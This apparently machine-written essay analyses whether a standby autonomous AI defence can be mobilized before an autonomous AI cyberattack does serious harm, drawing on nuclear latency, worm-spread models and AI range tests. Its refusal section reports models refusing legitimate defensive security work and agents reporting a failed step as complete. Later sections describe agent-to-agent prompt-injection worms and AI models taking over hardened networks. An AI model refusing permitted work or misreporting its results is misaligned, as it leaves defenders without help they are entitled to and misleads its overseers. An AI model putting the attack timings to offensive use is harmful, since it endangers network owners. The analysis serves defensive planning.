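# Can a standby AI capability be mobilized before an autonomous AI attack does its damage?

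## What a standby capability is and why its speed matters

A standby AI capability is an autonomous AI system that a state or company has, or could quickly complete, but deliberately keeps out of operation. The owner normally relies on less autonomous software and activates the reserve only when someone else attacks with an autonomous AI, or when such a system escapes its operators' control. This plan depends heavily on timing. If the reserve takes three weeks to come into service and the attack does most of its damage in three days, the owner gets very little protection.

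### Tools and agents

Tool AI answers, analyses or recommends, and leaves action to people. An autonomous AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. Suppose a company's security staff notice a login from an unfamiliar country. A tool would list likely explanations and suggest disabling the account. An agent would disable the account, search the logs of neighbouring machines for signs of the same intruder and disconnect any that looked infected, and the staff would find out afterwards. Both could run on the same model. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the components that turn a chat model into an agent: a reasoning loop, a memory that persists between steps, and live connections to databases, other programs and the command line.

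The line between tool and agent is blurry. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to the system. The paper's example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Affordances matter most for a standby capability, because an owner can withhold them without making the system less intelligent.

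Bengio and his co-authors prefer AI tools to agents. They argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gather power. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm. The operator's software would block the action if the estimate passed a set limit. This protects people only from agents whose operators have installed the guardrail, which an attacker presumably would not do.

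This raises the worry that defenders who have only tools will lose to attackers who use agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which reviews published systems on both sides, offers some evidence for it. Attack systems increasingly chain reconnaissance, planning and exploitation together, and they work faster and more cheaply than human testers. Few defensive systems run from start to finish without human approval, and those with any authority to act usually have it only for low-risk work such as handling alerts. The survey attributes this to a deliberate trade-off in favour of explainability and risk management rather than a lack of capability. That matters for the standby idea, because defenders who could not build autonomous systems would have nothing to hold in reserve. The survey is weaker evidence about who would win, since most of the systems it covers never faced a live opponent.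 Defenders also have fast automation that works without agents, such as a rule that locks an account after repeated failed logins.

Refusals add to the imbalance. General-purpose models decline some requests that look like hacking, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that they also turn away legitimate defenders, refusing 43.8% of system-hardening requests and 34.3% of malware-analysis requests. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent in the middle of an incident may simply fail at that step and report the job complete. Attackers can pick a model without such refusals or train them away. The experiment covered people talking to models, so applying its findings to agents is an inference, but anyone planning a reserve built on a general-purpose model would want to test how its agents handle refusals well before an emergency. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks,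 We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most existing safeguards restrict a model's training data, outputs or users, and rest on assumptions about attackers that become less reliable as agents spread.

### The standby proposal

A defender worried about autonomous attacks could run autonomous agents all the time, but would then have to accept their risks every day. An agent with broad privileges can do damage by mistake, and hostile text in its input can turn it against its owner. Bengio and colleagues also fear losing control of the most capable systems. Using only tools avoids most of these risks but leaves the defender exposed to the attack that tools cannot handle. The standby proposal is a compromise in which the defender keeps autonomy available but takes on its risks only in an emergency, when the alternative is presumably worse.

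No single paper is the standard statement of the standby proposal, and the closest published work stops short of it. Near the end of a long case against agents, Bengio and colleagues concede that a safe agentic superintelligence may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, because hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent, and treaties and regulation can reduce that risk but not remove it. They propose using a trustworthy non-agentic system to research whether anyone can build a safe agent at all. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recommends preparing dedicated teams and prepositioning resources in case a malicious AI escapes human control. It also notes that the United States has developed many military options that it chose not to deploy, and suggests readying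 a wide range of options. It does not say that one of them should be an autonomous AI, as the standby proposal does.

The compromise has drawbacks. Someone could still steal an idle system's model weights, and its owner knows less about how it behaves in the field than the owner of a system in daily use. Rivals may also doubt that the system is idle. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one actor considers reasonable hedging can appear to others as aggression.

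### The nuclear precedent

The idea of deliberately stopping short of a weapon comes from nuclear strategy. A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology to make a bomb but has not made one. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea to the start of the nuclear age, but it entered modern disarmament debates with Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition*, which proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads and keep the capacity to rebuild them. Latency has been common in practice. According to Lodgaard's review of a book on the subject by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, Fuhrmann counted thirteen countries between 1939 and 2012 that could produce fissile material only in laboratory quantities, ten that could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten that became fully armed. Japan is the usual example of latency.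 Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, cites a 1999 American intelligence assessment that Japan could have a crude device within a year, while other analysts' estimates range from under six months to two years. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, since Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, found that journalists, diplomats and scholars had exaggerated how many states could build a weapon quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, explains that speed matters to the strategy because an adversary facing a long timeline may expect to stop the bomb before it exists. Sceptics most often point to quick conquest. Germany and the Soviet Union annexed Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and probably no non-nuclear state today could assemble a weapon fast enough to matter in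 a war like that.

Delay matters less for a latent bomb than for a standby AI. The bomb is mainly meant to deter, and Fuhrmann allows that the prospect of retaliation could deter an aggressor even if it came months or a few years after the attack. A standby AI has to limit damage while the attack is under way. It may also deter some human attackers, but Generous and colleagues doubt that threats of punishment would work on a rogue AI, which might not weigh costs as a government does. Against such an opponent, a standby AI is useful only if it is mobilized in time to limit the damage.

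### The "too late" objection

The case against the proposal is short:

1. Autonomous agents attack at machine speed, so the time to serious harm is short. (This is the time from the start of an attack to the point after which a response can no longer prevent most of the damage.)
2. Mobilization runs at the speed of people and institutions. Somebody has to detect the danger and decide to act, and then staff have to activate the system, test it and field it, that is, put it to work in the networks or institutions it is there to protect.
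3. So the reserve arrives after most of the harm.

Whether a standby capability can be mobilized in time is an empirical question. It depends on how long mobilization takes and how long the attack takes to do its damage. Both could in principle be measured, and both may differ between a computer network, a financial market and a public debate.

An agent may complete a step in seconds, but an attack takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step. The premise that AI attacks are fast looks strongest inside a computer network, where nearly every step is digital. Influencing an election takes longer, because software can write a million messages in an afternoon but voters still have to read them and change their minds. Mazarr, who developed Schell's idea in the 1990s under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals", makes a related argument about national power in *Promoting Stability on the Path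 to Superintelligence*. He expects very capable AI to arrive gradually and unevenly across domains, with many of its advantages taking years to materialize because people must first validate discoveries and manufacture goods. His subject is the balance between great powers, so the argument applies only loosely to attacks, but it does show why the speed of an attack depends on what the AI is trying to change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* uses the phrase "at machine speed" to describe how systems are compromised through a hijacked agent, without a measured time from entry to serious harm.

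How well the premise about slow institutions holds varies just as much. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as an attempt to keep military development in step with science, and they expect AI to break that synchronization. In their examples, even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, and the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. Those delays come from designing and building hardware. A company that wants to run finished software it already holds on its own network doesn't need anyone else's factory and may not need anyone else's permission. A bank would have a harder time, because regulation in financial services limits how much autonomy defensive agents may have and restricts realistic testing of them, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The survey also reports Knack and Burke's finding that autonomous defence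 agents can detect and contain threats rapidly, but that irreversible actions require explicit limits on authority and clear rules for escalation. Software may therefore be able to handle most of the response, with only a few consequential decisions made at human speed.

Even if an attack unfolds faster than an institution can mobilize its standby capability, the capability can be ready in time if mobilization starts early enough. Mobilization time runs from the first usable sign of danger, which may precede the attack, to when the standby capability takes effect. Strategic warning is evidence, before any attack, that another actor is acquiring or preparing to use a dangerous capability. Tactical warning is evidence that an attack has begun or is about to begin. An owner who acts on strategic warning can spend weeks on activation and testing before any harm occurs, but one who has only tactical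 warning must do most of that work during the attack.

### Three starting points

How much work remains depends on what the owner has in reserve, and people who argue about standby AI do not always mean the same thing by the term.

The main case here is a finished system that is switched off. Its developers have trained it and built the software that lets it act, so the remaining work is to supply computing power, permissions and current data, test the system in the conditions it will face, and field it. Readiness still varies within this case. In cold standby, the system sits in storage, untested. In warm standby, its owner tests and exercises it regularly. In hot standby, it runs continuously but cannot act. Higher readiness should save time, but it brings back some of the everyday risk that the owner wanted to avoid. A finished system is close to the best case for the proposal, so if it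 comes too late in some domain, the other versions will rarely do better.

An owner might instead have a capable tool model in daily use that lacks the tools and permissions to act. Turning such a model into an agent takes little technical work, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Their Scientist AI would keep no memory between queries. To make an agent of it, someone would ask what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and feed the system's output and the new observations into the next query, repeatedly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes several attack systems that complete tasks the underlying model refuses when a person asks directly, and it takes this as a sign that the offensive power comes from the surrounding software. An owner could probably write or adapt such software much faster than it could train a model, and attackers benefit from this too. Granting credentials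 and finding out how the new combination behaves would take longer. A finished agent would usually be faster to mobilize, but staff who work with a tool model every day might get it into action sooner than an agent that has been in cold storage for two years.

The third possibility is a system that nobody has trained yet. A developer has the data, computing power and staff, and intends to build the system when the need arises. This is the slowest option and the closest match to nuclear latency. Iraq tried the nuclear version after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to obtain a crude bomb, which he hoped to have by April 1991. As Fuhrmann recounts, the American-led coalition launched its ground war on 24 February and declared Kuwait liberated four days later, several weeks before Saddam's target date.

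## When a late response still helps

Iraq's crash programme missed its war by several weeks. A simple inequality describes the same race for a standby AI.

### The timing condition

Mobilization time, M, is the sum of six steps:

M = detection + confirmation + decision + activation + testing + fielding

Confirmation is the step in which defenders satisfy themselves that an alert is not a false alarm. If the first usable sign of danger comes W hours before the attack, and mobilization starts then, the reserve takes effect M − W hours after the attack begins. It arrives in time when that is less than H, the time to serious harm:

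M − W < H

Suppose mobilization takes 72 hours and the attack does most of its damage in the first 48. With no warning, the reserve takes effect 24 hours after most of the damage is done. With 36 hours of warning, it takes effect 36 hours into the attack, 12 hours before the 48-hour mark.

W can also be negative. If an intruder works for two days before leaving any usable trace, W is minus 48 hours and the same reserve takes effect 120 hours into the attack. A slow attack can beat a defender this way. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that would travel only inside connections people were already making. It would spread slowly but look almost like normal traffic, and the paper estimates it could arguably have taken over ten million machines.

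Adding up the steps assumes that each begins when the previous one ends. M is shorter if the owner tests the system while managers are still deciding. A more common mistake is probably to time one step and forget the others. *Machine Speed is a lie*, by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, criticizes AI products that speed up the sorting of security alerts on these grounds. The security firm CrowdStrike put the average time an intruder takes to move from one machine to another at 29 minutes in 2025. If cleanup takes 30 minutes, the average intruder reaches a second machine before cleanup is finished, even if sorting is instant.

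### Why averages mislead

These quantities vary from one attack to the next, so comparing their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose the reserve always takes effect 20 hours into an attack, and H is equally likely to be 6 hours or 42. The average H is 24 hours, which suggests the reserve will act in time, but it will be too late in half of attacks. A planner needs the probability that M − W is less than H across the range of possible attacks.

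Chance alone can make a large difference to how far a worm spreads in its first hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm modelled on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours in July 2001. After four hours the simulated worm had reached 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but a planner who wanted to be right in 95 outbreaks out of 100 had to allow for 80%. The worm was the same in every run, but in some runs it happened to find several victims early and kept that lead. The paper judged all its defences by the 95th percentile, since a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

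How long a defender can delay damage also depends on the attacker. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) tested three automated defenders against three automated attackers in a simulated network, and reported how long each defender could, with 95% probability, delay the attacker's first damaging action. Against the baseline attacker, the baseline defender did best, at 15 time steps compared with 11 for the other two. Against a stealthy attacker and an aggressive one, a different defender held out longest. An owner who tested the reserve against one kind of attacker would learn rather little about its chances against another.

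M and H may also be linked. Staniford and colleagues point out that in 2002 experts identified new worms mainly by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which an attacker could have knocked out during the main attack. An attacker who plans that far ahead is likely to be fast too, so a long M would tend to come with a short H. If so, an estimate that treats the two as independent will be too optimistic.

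### Three shapes of damage

A reserve that fails the condition may still prevent some of the harm. How much it prevents depends on how the damage is spread over time.

Some attacks do all their harm in a single irreversible event, such as publishing stolen files or wiping the only backups. A reserve that takes effect a minute before the event is as good as one that takes effect a week before, but one that takes effect afterward is too late to prevent any of the harm. The defender seldom knows when the event will happen. Code Red partly fits this pattern. Shakkottai and Srikant explain in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that the worm's author programmed it to spread first and to attack certain websites at a preselected time, so defenders had a grace period while it spread.

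Other damage accumulates steadily, as when a fraud drains the same sum every day, so each hour of delay adds the same loss. If such an attack would run for ten days, a reserve that arrives after three days prevents 70% of the loss, and one that arrives after eight still prevents 20%. The cut-off H falls on day five, but the benefit of responding does not drop suddenly at that point. The "too late" objection is weakest for this kind of damage.

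Damage can also spread exponentially and then level off, because every machine that the attack takes over helps to take over more. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and K is the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, the share grows at the rate

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Growth speeds up as infected machines multiply (the factor a) and slows as targets run out (the factor 1 − a), which produces an S-shaped curve. Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to Code Red and got a K of about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the worm goes from 10% to 90% of its targets in about two hours and twenty-five minutes. A defence that stops all further spread saves nearly all the targets if it acts before this period, and very few if it acts afterwards. In the early phase, delaying the defence by one doubling time doubles the final number of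 victims.

Small details can change how an attack spreads. The first version of Code Red had a bug in its random-number generator that made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. The number of infected machines grew linearly and never became large. A version without the bug appeared six days later and infected 360,000 servers.

People who worry about autonomous attacks usually have exponential spread in mind. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that small AI models could clone themselves and infect internet-connected devices such as televisions and household appliances, according to the CBS News article *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

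### Slammer

The best-measured example of very fast spread is Slammer, also known as Sapphire, which began infecting machines that ran Microsoft's database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from traffic monitors on several networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The monitors detected 74,856 infected addresses, a lower bound on the total. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or roughly two minutes and twenty seconds at that rate.

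By the same arithmetic, a defence that froze the worm after one minute would have limited it to about 130 infected machines. After a minute and a half the total would have been about 1,500, and after two minutes nearly 18,000.

The real worm fell behind this schedule towards the end. After about three minutes its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and parts of the internet had no bandwidth left for more. It still reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red's numbers had doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer spread faster mostly because it fitted into a single small packet that a machine could send out as fast as its connection allowed, while Code Red had to wait for each target to answer.

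Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The traffic was easy to block because it used a port that little else needed. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had found nearly all of them long before even the earliest filters were in place.

The filters did, however, reduce the harm from Slammer's traffic. The worm carried no destructive code, but the flood of traffic it generated disrupted other services. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failed cash machines and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. That harm continued for as long as infected machines kept sending, so a filter installed after an hour could still relieve a good deal of congestion,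 though it was far too late to prevent infection. A late filter would not have helped in this way against a subtler worm, which could have stopped probing once it ran out of targets and stayed on 75,000 machines until its author wanted to use them. Identifying the attack would then have taken hours or days.

### How soon and how widely

Staniford and colleagues had predicted such a worm the year before. In their simulation, a worm that started from a list of 10,000 likely victims and divided the remaining search among its copies infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They estimated that the time could fall below thirty seconds if the attacker had a complete list of targets beforehand. People needed hours at the very least to identify a worm by discussing it. The researchers concluded that detection and response to the fastest worms would have to be automatic,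 and that the blocking programs would have to run either on a very large share of machines or throughout the internet's backbone.

*Internet Quarantine* quantified both requirements. Moore, Shannon and their co-authors defined a defence's reaction time as the time to detect the worm, tell every participant and start blocking. This excludes time for decision and testing, so it is shorter than M would be for a standby AI. They compared blacklisting, which blocks traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks traffic that matches a signature of the worm. They counted a worm as contained if it reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in 24 hours.

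Blacklisting contained a worm like Code Red if every machine on the internet took part and the reaction time was under 20 minutes. With a slower reaction, the outbreak continued because an infected machine typically found its next victim before it was blocked. Content filtering allowed two hours, because a single signature stops every copy of the worm. For a worm that probed ten times as fast as Code Red, defenders had 3 minutes with blacklisting and 18 with filtering to hold infection to 10%. At a hundred times Code Red's rate, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

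Coverage mattered as much as speed. When half of all customer networks (more than 5,000) installed filters, the defence could not keep even Code Red from infecting more than 10% of its targets. Filters at the 100 largest networks did much better, because those networks carry traffic for everyone else and were on 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still reached at least 18% of its targets through the remaining 0.3%, even when the defence reacted in under a second. Moore and colleagues thought containment would work only if the largest operators cooperated extensively.

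The outcome for a standby capability can therefore depend on fielding, the last term in M. A reserve that starts instantly on one company's network may protect that company. But to stop an epidemic, it would need access to nearly all the routes the attack can take, and somebody would have to arrange that access beforehand.

### A race between two growing systems

A filter can stop a worm without following it from machine to machine, but a standby AI might have to spread through the same networks one machine at a time, taking time to set up each new copy. The attacking and defending copies would then be two growing populations in competition, and a simple model shows how a late start hurts the defense. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

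Let the attack start from one copy and double every d1 hours. The defence starts T hours later, also from one copy, and doubles every d2 hours. At hour t the attack has 2^(t/d1) copies and the defence has 2^((t − T)/d2). The two are equal when the exponents are equal, which happens at

t = T·d1/(d1 − d2)

The defence catches up only if d2 is smaller than d1, and by the time it does, the attack has grown to 2^(T/(d1 − d2)) times its original size.

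| Attack doubles every (d1) | Defence doubles every (d2) | Defence starts at (T) | Catches up at | Attack's size by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | hour 5 | hour 10 | 32 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | hour 10 | hour 20 | 1,024 |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | hour 11 | hour 22 | 2,048 |
| 2 hours | 1.5 hours | hour 10 | hour 40 | about 1 million |
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | hour 10 | hour 20 | about 1 million |
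| 2 hours | 2 hours | any later hour | never | no limit |

With d1 = 2, d2 = 1 and T = 10, the attack has 32 copies when the defence starts and 1,024 when the defence catches up at hour 20. Each additional hour before the defence starts doubles the number of attacking copies at the point where it catches up. A small advantage in speed helps little, as the row with d2 = 1.5 shows.

The row in which the attack doubles every hour is perhaps the most worrying for the standby idea. Both sides are twice as fast as in the main example, and the defence still catches up at hour 20, but the attack is then about a thousand times larger than it was at that hour in the main example. Faster AI on both sides does not cancel out if people still take ten hours to start the defence. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gets a more comforting result from a model in which vulnerabilities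 keep arriving and defenders keep patching them. The expected size of the attack surface stays at 42.48% when AI speeds up both sides fourfold, and rises to 80.54% when only the attackers have AI. The two results are compatible because the queueing model assumes defenders who are always at work, while a standby capability has to be started first.

Nobody can yet put real values of d1 and d2 into the formula for AI agents. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), there is no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo, and reports of very fast agents do not establish that either side has an advantage.

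### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the attack never runs out of targets, that both sides start equally small and that neither adapts to the other. All three assumptions are wrong for real networks, though they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

When the number of targets is finite, the defence has a deadline. With N vulnerable machines, it has to catch up before the attack reaches all of them, which requires T to be less than about (d1 − d2)·log₂N. With 75,000 machines, d1 = 2 and d2 = 1, the defence must start within about 16 hours. With d2 = 1.5, it has about 8. These figures are rough, because growth slows near the end, but they show why a larger network gives defenders little extra time. Shakkottai and Srikant reach the same conclusion with a more careful model, in which the time available grows only with the logarithm of the population. They estimate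 this time at about 7 hours for a worm like Code Red and about 8 minutes for one like Slammer. Ten times as many machines would add little more than an hour for Code Red.

Their paper also shows that a defence works much better when it can multiply. They first modelled a fixed set of servers, each able to hand out 300 patches in the time one copy of the worm infects one machine. Against a worm like Code Red, this left about 200,000 machines infected after 7 hours. They then let every patched machine pass the patch on. Spreading at twice the worm's rate, these patches held the infection to the order of 1,000 machines and wiped it out in about 5 hours. The model favours the defender by assuming that few machines are infected when the patch comes out and that a patch cures an infected machine. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, found that the final number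 of victims grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of infection rate to patch rate, so slowing the attack can help as much as speeding up the defence.

Assuming an equal start can underestimate the defender, who may have prepared. If the defence in the main example begins with 16 copies instead of one, it catches up at hour 12, when the attack has 64 copies instead of 1,024. If it begins with more than 32, it is ahead as soon as it starts and stays ahead even if it grows no faster than the attack. So readiness in many places can substitute for speed, up to a point. Vigilante, a research system from 2005, relied on this. A few machines act as detectors, and when a worm hits one of them, it produces a short proof of the flaw, which other machines can check and turn into a filter. *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem*, by Aspnes, Saia and colleagues, reports that for Slammer these three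 steps took 18, 10 and 24 milliseconds, and that with detectors on one machine in a thousand the worm reached no more than 5% of its targets. The paper also proves that such alerts can overcome a small head start and leave only a vanishingly small share of a large network infected, as long as they spread fast enough. The system needs no human approval, and the network that carries the alerts is in place before the worm appears.

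Research on counter-worms comes closest to testing the standby idea. A counter-worm spreads through the same security holes as a hostile worm to remove it or protect machines from it. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed a method for turning a captured worm into one that disinfects machines, and found it effective in simulations of Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, though with important limitations. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* ranks several such defences mathematically and suggests that they might suit dedicated networks owned by a company or government agency, where the legal and ethical problems are smaller.

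Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *white worms don't work*, thought using counter-worms was a mistake. They simulated a hostile worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast counter-worm once the attacker held 0.01% of them, or 30 machines. In the median run, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the victims, because two populations that start at 30 to 1 and grow at the same rate leave the smaller one with about one machine in 31. Even a counter-worm released at the same instant as the attack would be expected to save only half. The assumption of equal speeds is open to question, but Weaver and Ellis defend it by arguing that an attacker can copy any trick that makes the counter-worm faster.

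Weaver and Ellis also dispute the assumption that nobody adapts. Attackers routinely close the hole they came in by so that no one else can take the machine from them, and a counter-worm that arrives later may find no way in. A counter-worm can also do damage. In 2003 a worm called Welchia removed a rival named Blaster and installed the patch against it, but Welchia's probes flooded networks so heavily that they disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, which Blaster had not done. The best worm detectors of the time raised a false alarm just over once a day, so a defender who skipped the confirmation step to save time would sooner or later release a counter-worm when there was no attack.

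They recommend patch-management software, which an administrator installs on every machine in advance. It can be faster than any worm because it doesn't need to search for targets or break into them. MalwareTech similarly argues that the quickest responses don't need AI, since security software can disconnect a machine automatically when it detects password theft, and staff can reconnect it later if the alarm was false. This is a fair objection to a standby AI whose only job is to block known attacks. It is weaker when the attack keeps changing, which AI may make more common. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype that works on a longer timescale than traditional worms, which would give defenders more time, but that also devised a separate attack for each target. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026),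 the prototype copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines in fifteen week-long runs on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33. Moore and his co-authors noted in *Internet Quarantine* that a worm with a different form on every machine would need a separate signature for each, which would make content filtering no better than blacklisting. At Code Red's speed, defenders would then have 20 minutes to react instead of two hours.

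Infection can also spread among AI agents when one agent reads hostile instructions in another's messages or files and passes them on. The evidence on how infections grow over time is mixed. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), total infections grew roughly linearly, because the supply of clean agents shrank and many infected agents never passed the infection on. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an exponential outbreak that levels off below 100% of agents, when the number of new infections equals the number of infected agents that operators reset. If each agent contacts five others per cycle and operators reset 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of agents end up infected, even when they all run the most resistant model tested.

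In that model, a defender who arrives after the peak can still greatly reduce infection, because the level at which infection settles depends on the reset rate, not on when resetting began. By the same formula, raising the rate to 50% per cycle would lower the infected share to about 37%, and a rate above two-thirds would end the outbreak. Late resetting would not undo whatever the infected agents had already done.

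## How fast AI agents attack computer networks

Worms such as Slammer are fast because they repeat one action. An intruder who wants a company's research files, or control of its machines, must complete several different steps in order, and until recently people did most of the later steps by hand. In laboratory tests, AI agents now complete all of them without help. Published intrusion times range from 27 seconds to almost two days, mainly because they cover different stages.

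### From first flaw to final objective

An intruder needs a weakness, such as a bug in a program or a password or key left where outsiders can find it. Searching for familiar weaknesses already takes little time. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is the agency's judgement, and it gave no measurements to support it.

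Flaws that nobody knows about are harder to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of an OpenAI model against real, current software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered new flaws in a widely used database, a modern phone and part of a common web browser. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. Irregular didn't report how long the model took, but that may not matter much to a defender. An attacker can search its own copies of the software for months and attack only after finding a flaw. The time to serious harm is measured from the start of the attack, so it usually doesn't include the search.

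The attacker must next break into the network. Zscaler, which sells network security, found that advanced AI models exploited weaknesses in companies' systems in 16 minutes in the fastest case, according to Underhill (2026), in *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises*. Many models can't yet break in alone. The consultancy Booz Allen compared 18 models, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke in from outside without a login, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When Booz Allen supplied a stolen employee login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. Real attackers often start with a login too. CrowdStrike traced more than a third of the cloud intrusions it handled in 2025 to a valid or abused login, as CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports.

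The most widely quoted speed in this field is CrowdStrike's average lateral-movement time. In 2025, financially motivated intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach another machine. CrowdStrike calls this 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds, compared with 51 seconds a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against these intrusions and presumably sees them mostly at its own customers, so its average may not be typical. Most of the attackers were people using ordinary tools.

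*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a comparable time from Booz Allen's tests on industrial systems. AI models went from a compromised machine at the edge of a network to the network that controls the equipment in just over 16 minutes. They met every objective in eight scenarios.

How long the last stage takes depends on what the attacker wants. Copying some files can be very quick, and MalwareTech cites a CrowdStrike figure of 4 minutes for data to start leaving a network. Taking over a well-protected network takes much longer. The best measurement of that is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5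 hours 18 minutes in its best run and 15.4 hours in the median run, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Stage | Best current time | Attacker | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a familiar flaw | Minutes | Attackers using AI, according to the NCSC | A judgement without measurements |
| Getting in | 16 minutes at the fastest | AI models in Zscaler's tests | A vendor's best case |
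| Reaching another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Criminals in CrowdStrike's 2025 cases | A vendor's cases, mostly not AI agents |
| Reaching industrial controls from the network's edge | Just over 16 minutes | AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory | An isolated test network |
| Taking over a hardened network | 15.4 hours at the median, 5 hours 18 minutes at the fastest | GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test | No security team |

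The times in the rows can't be meaningfully added up, because each comes from a different network and the last already includes some of the earlier stages. The last row is the most useful for a standby AI, because an intruder that has only reached a second machine has usually not yet done serious harm, but one that controls the whole network can do almost any harm.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI calls a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a route that the builders didn't know about. AISI told the agents only their goal, which was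 to take control of the company's research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Its median run time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

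If control of the research systems counts as serious harm and defenders had noticed the agent's first move, a reserve that took effect five hours later would have been in time in all 12 runs. A reserve that needed 12 hours would have been in time in at least half of them, and one that needed a full day would have been too late in at least half. Against GPT-6 Astra, the previous version of the model, the one-day reserve would have been in time in at least half of the completed runs.

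A real attack could be faster or slower than these times because of the conditions of the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several that favoured the attacker. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. This is probably the most important gap, since a security team that disconnected a machine halfway through could set the agent back hours or stop it altogether. The software also lacked the previous few months of security updates, and one of Windows's built-in protections for stored logins was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

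AISI also mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no logins, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started with a foothold in the network. The time of 5 hours 18 minutes therefore excludes most of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

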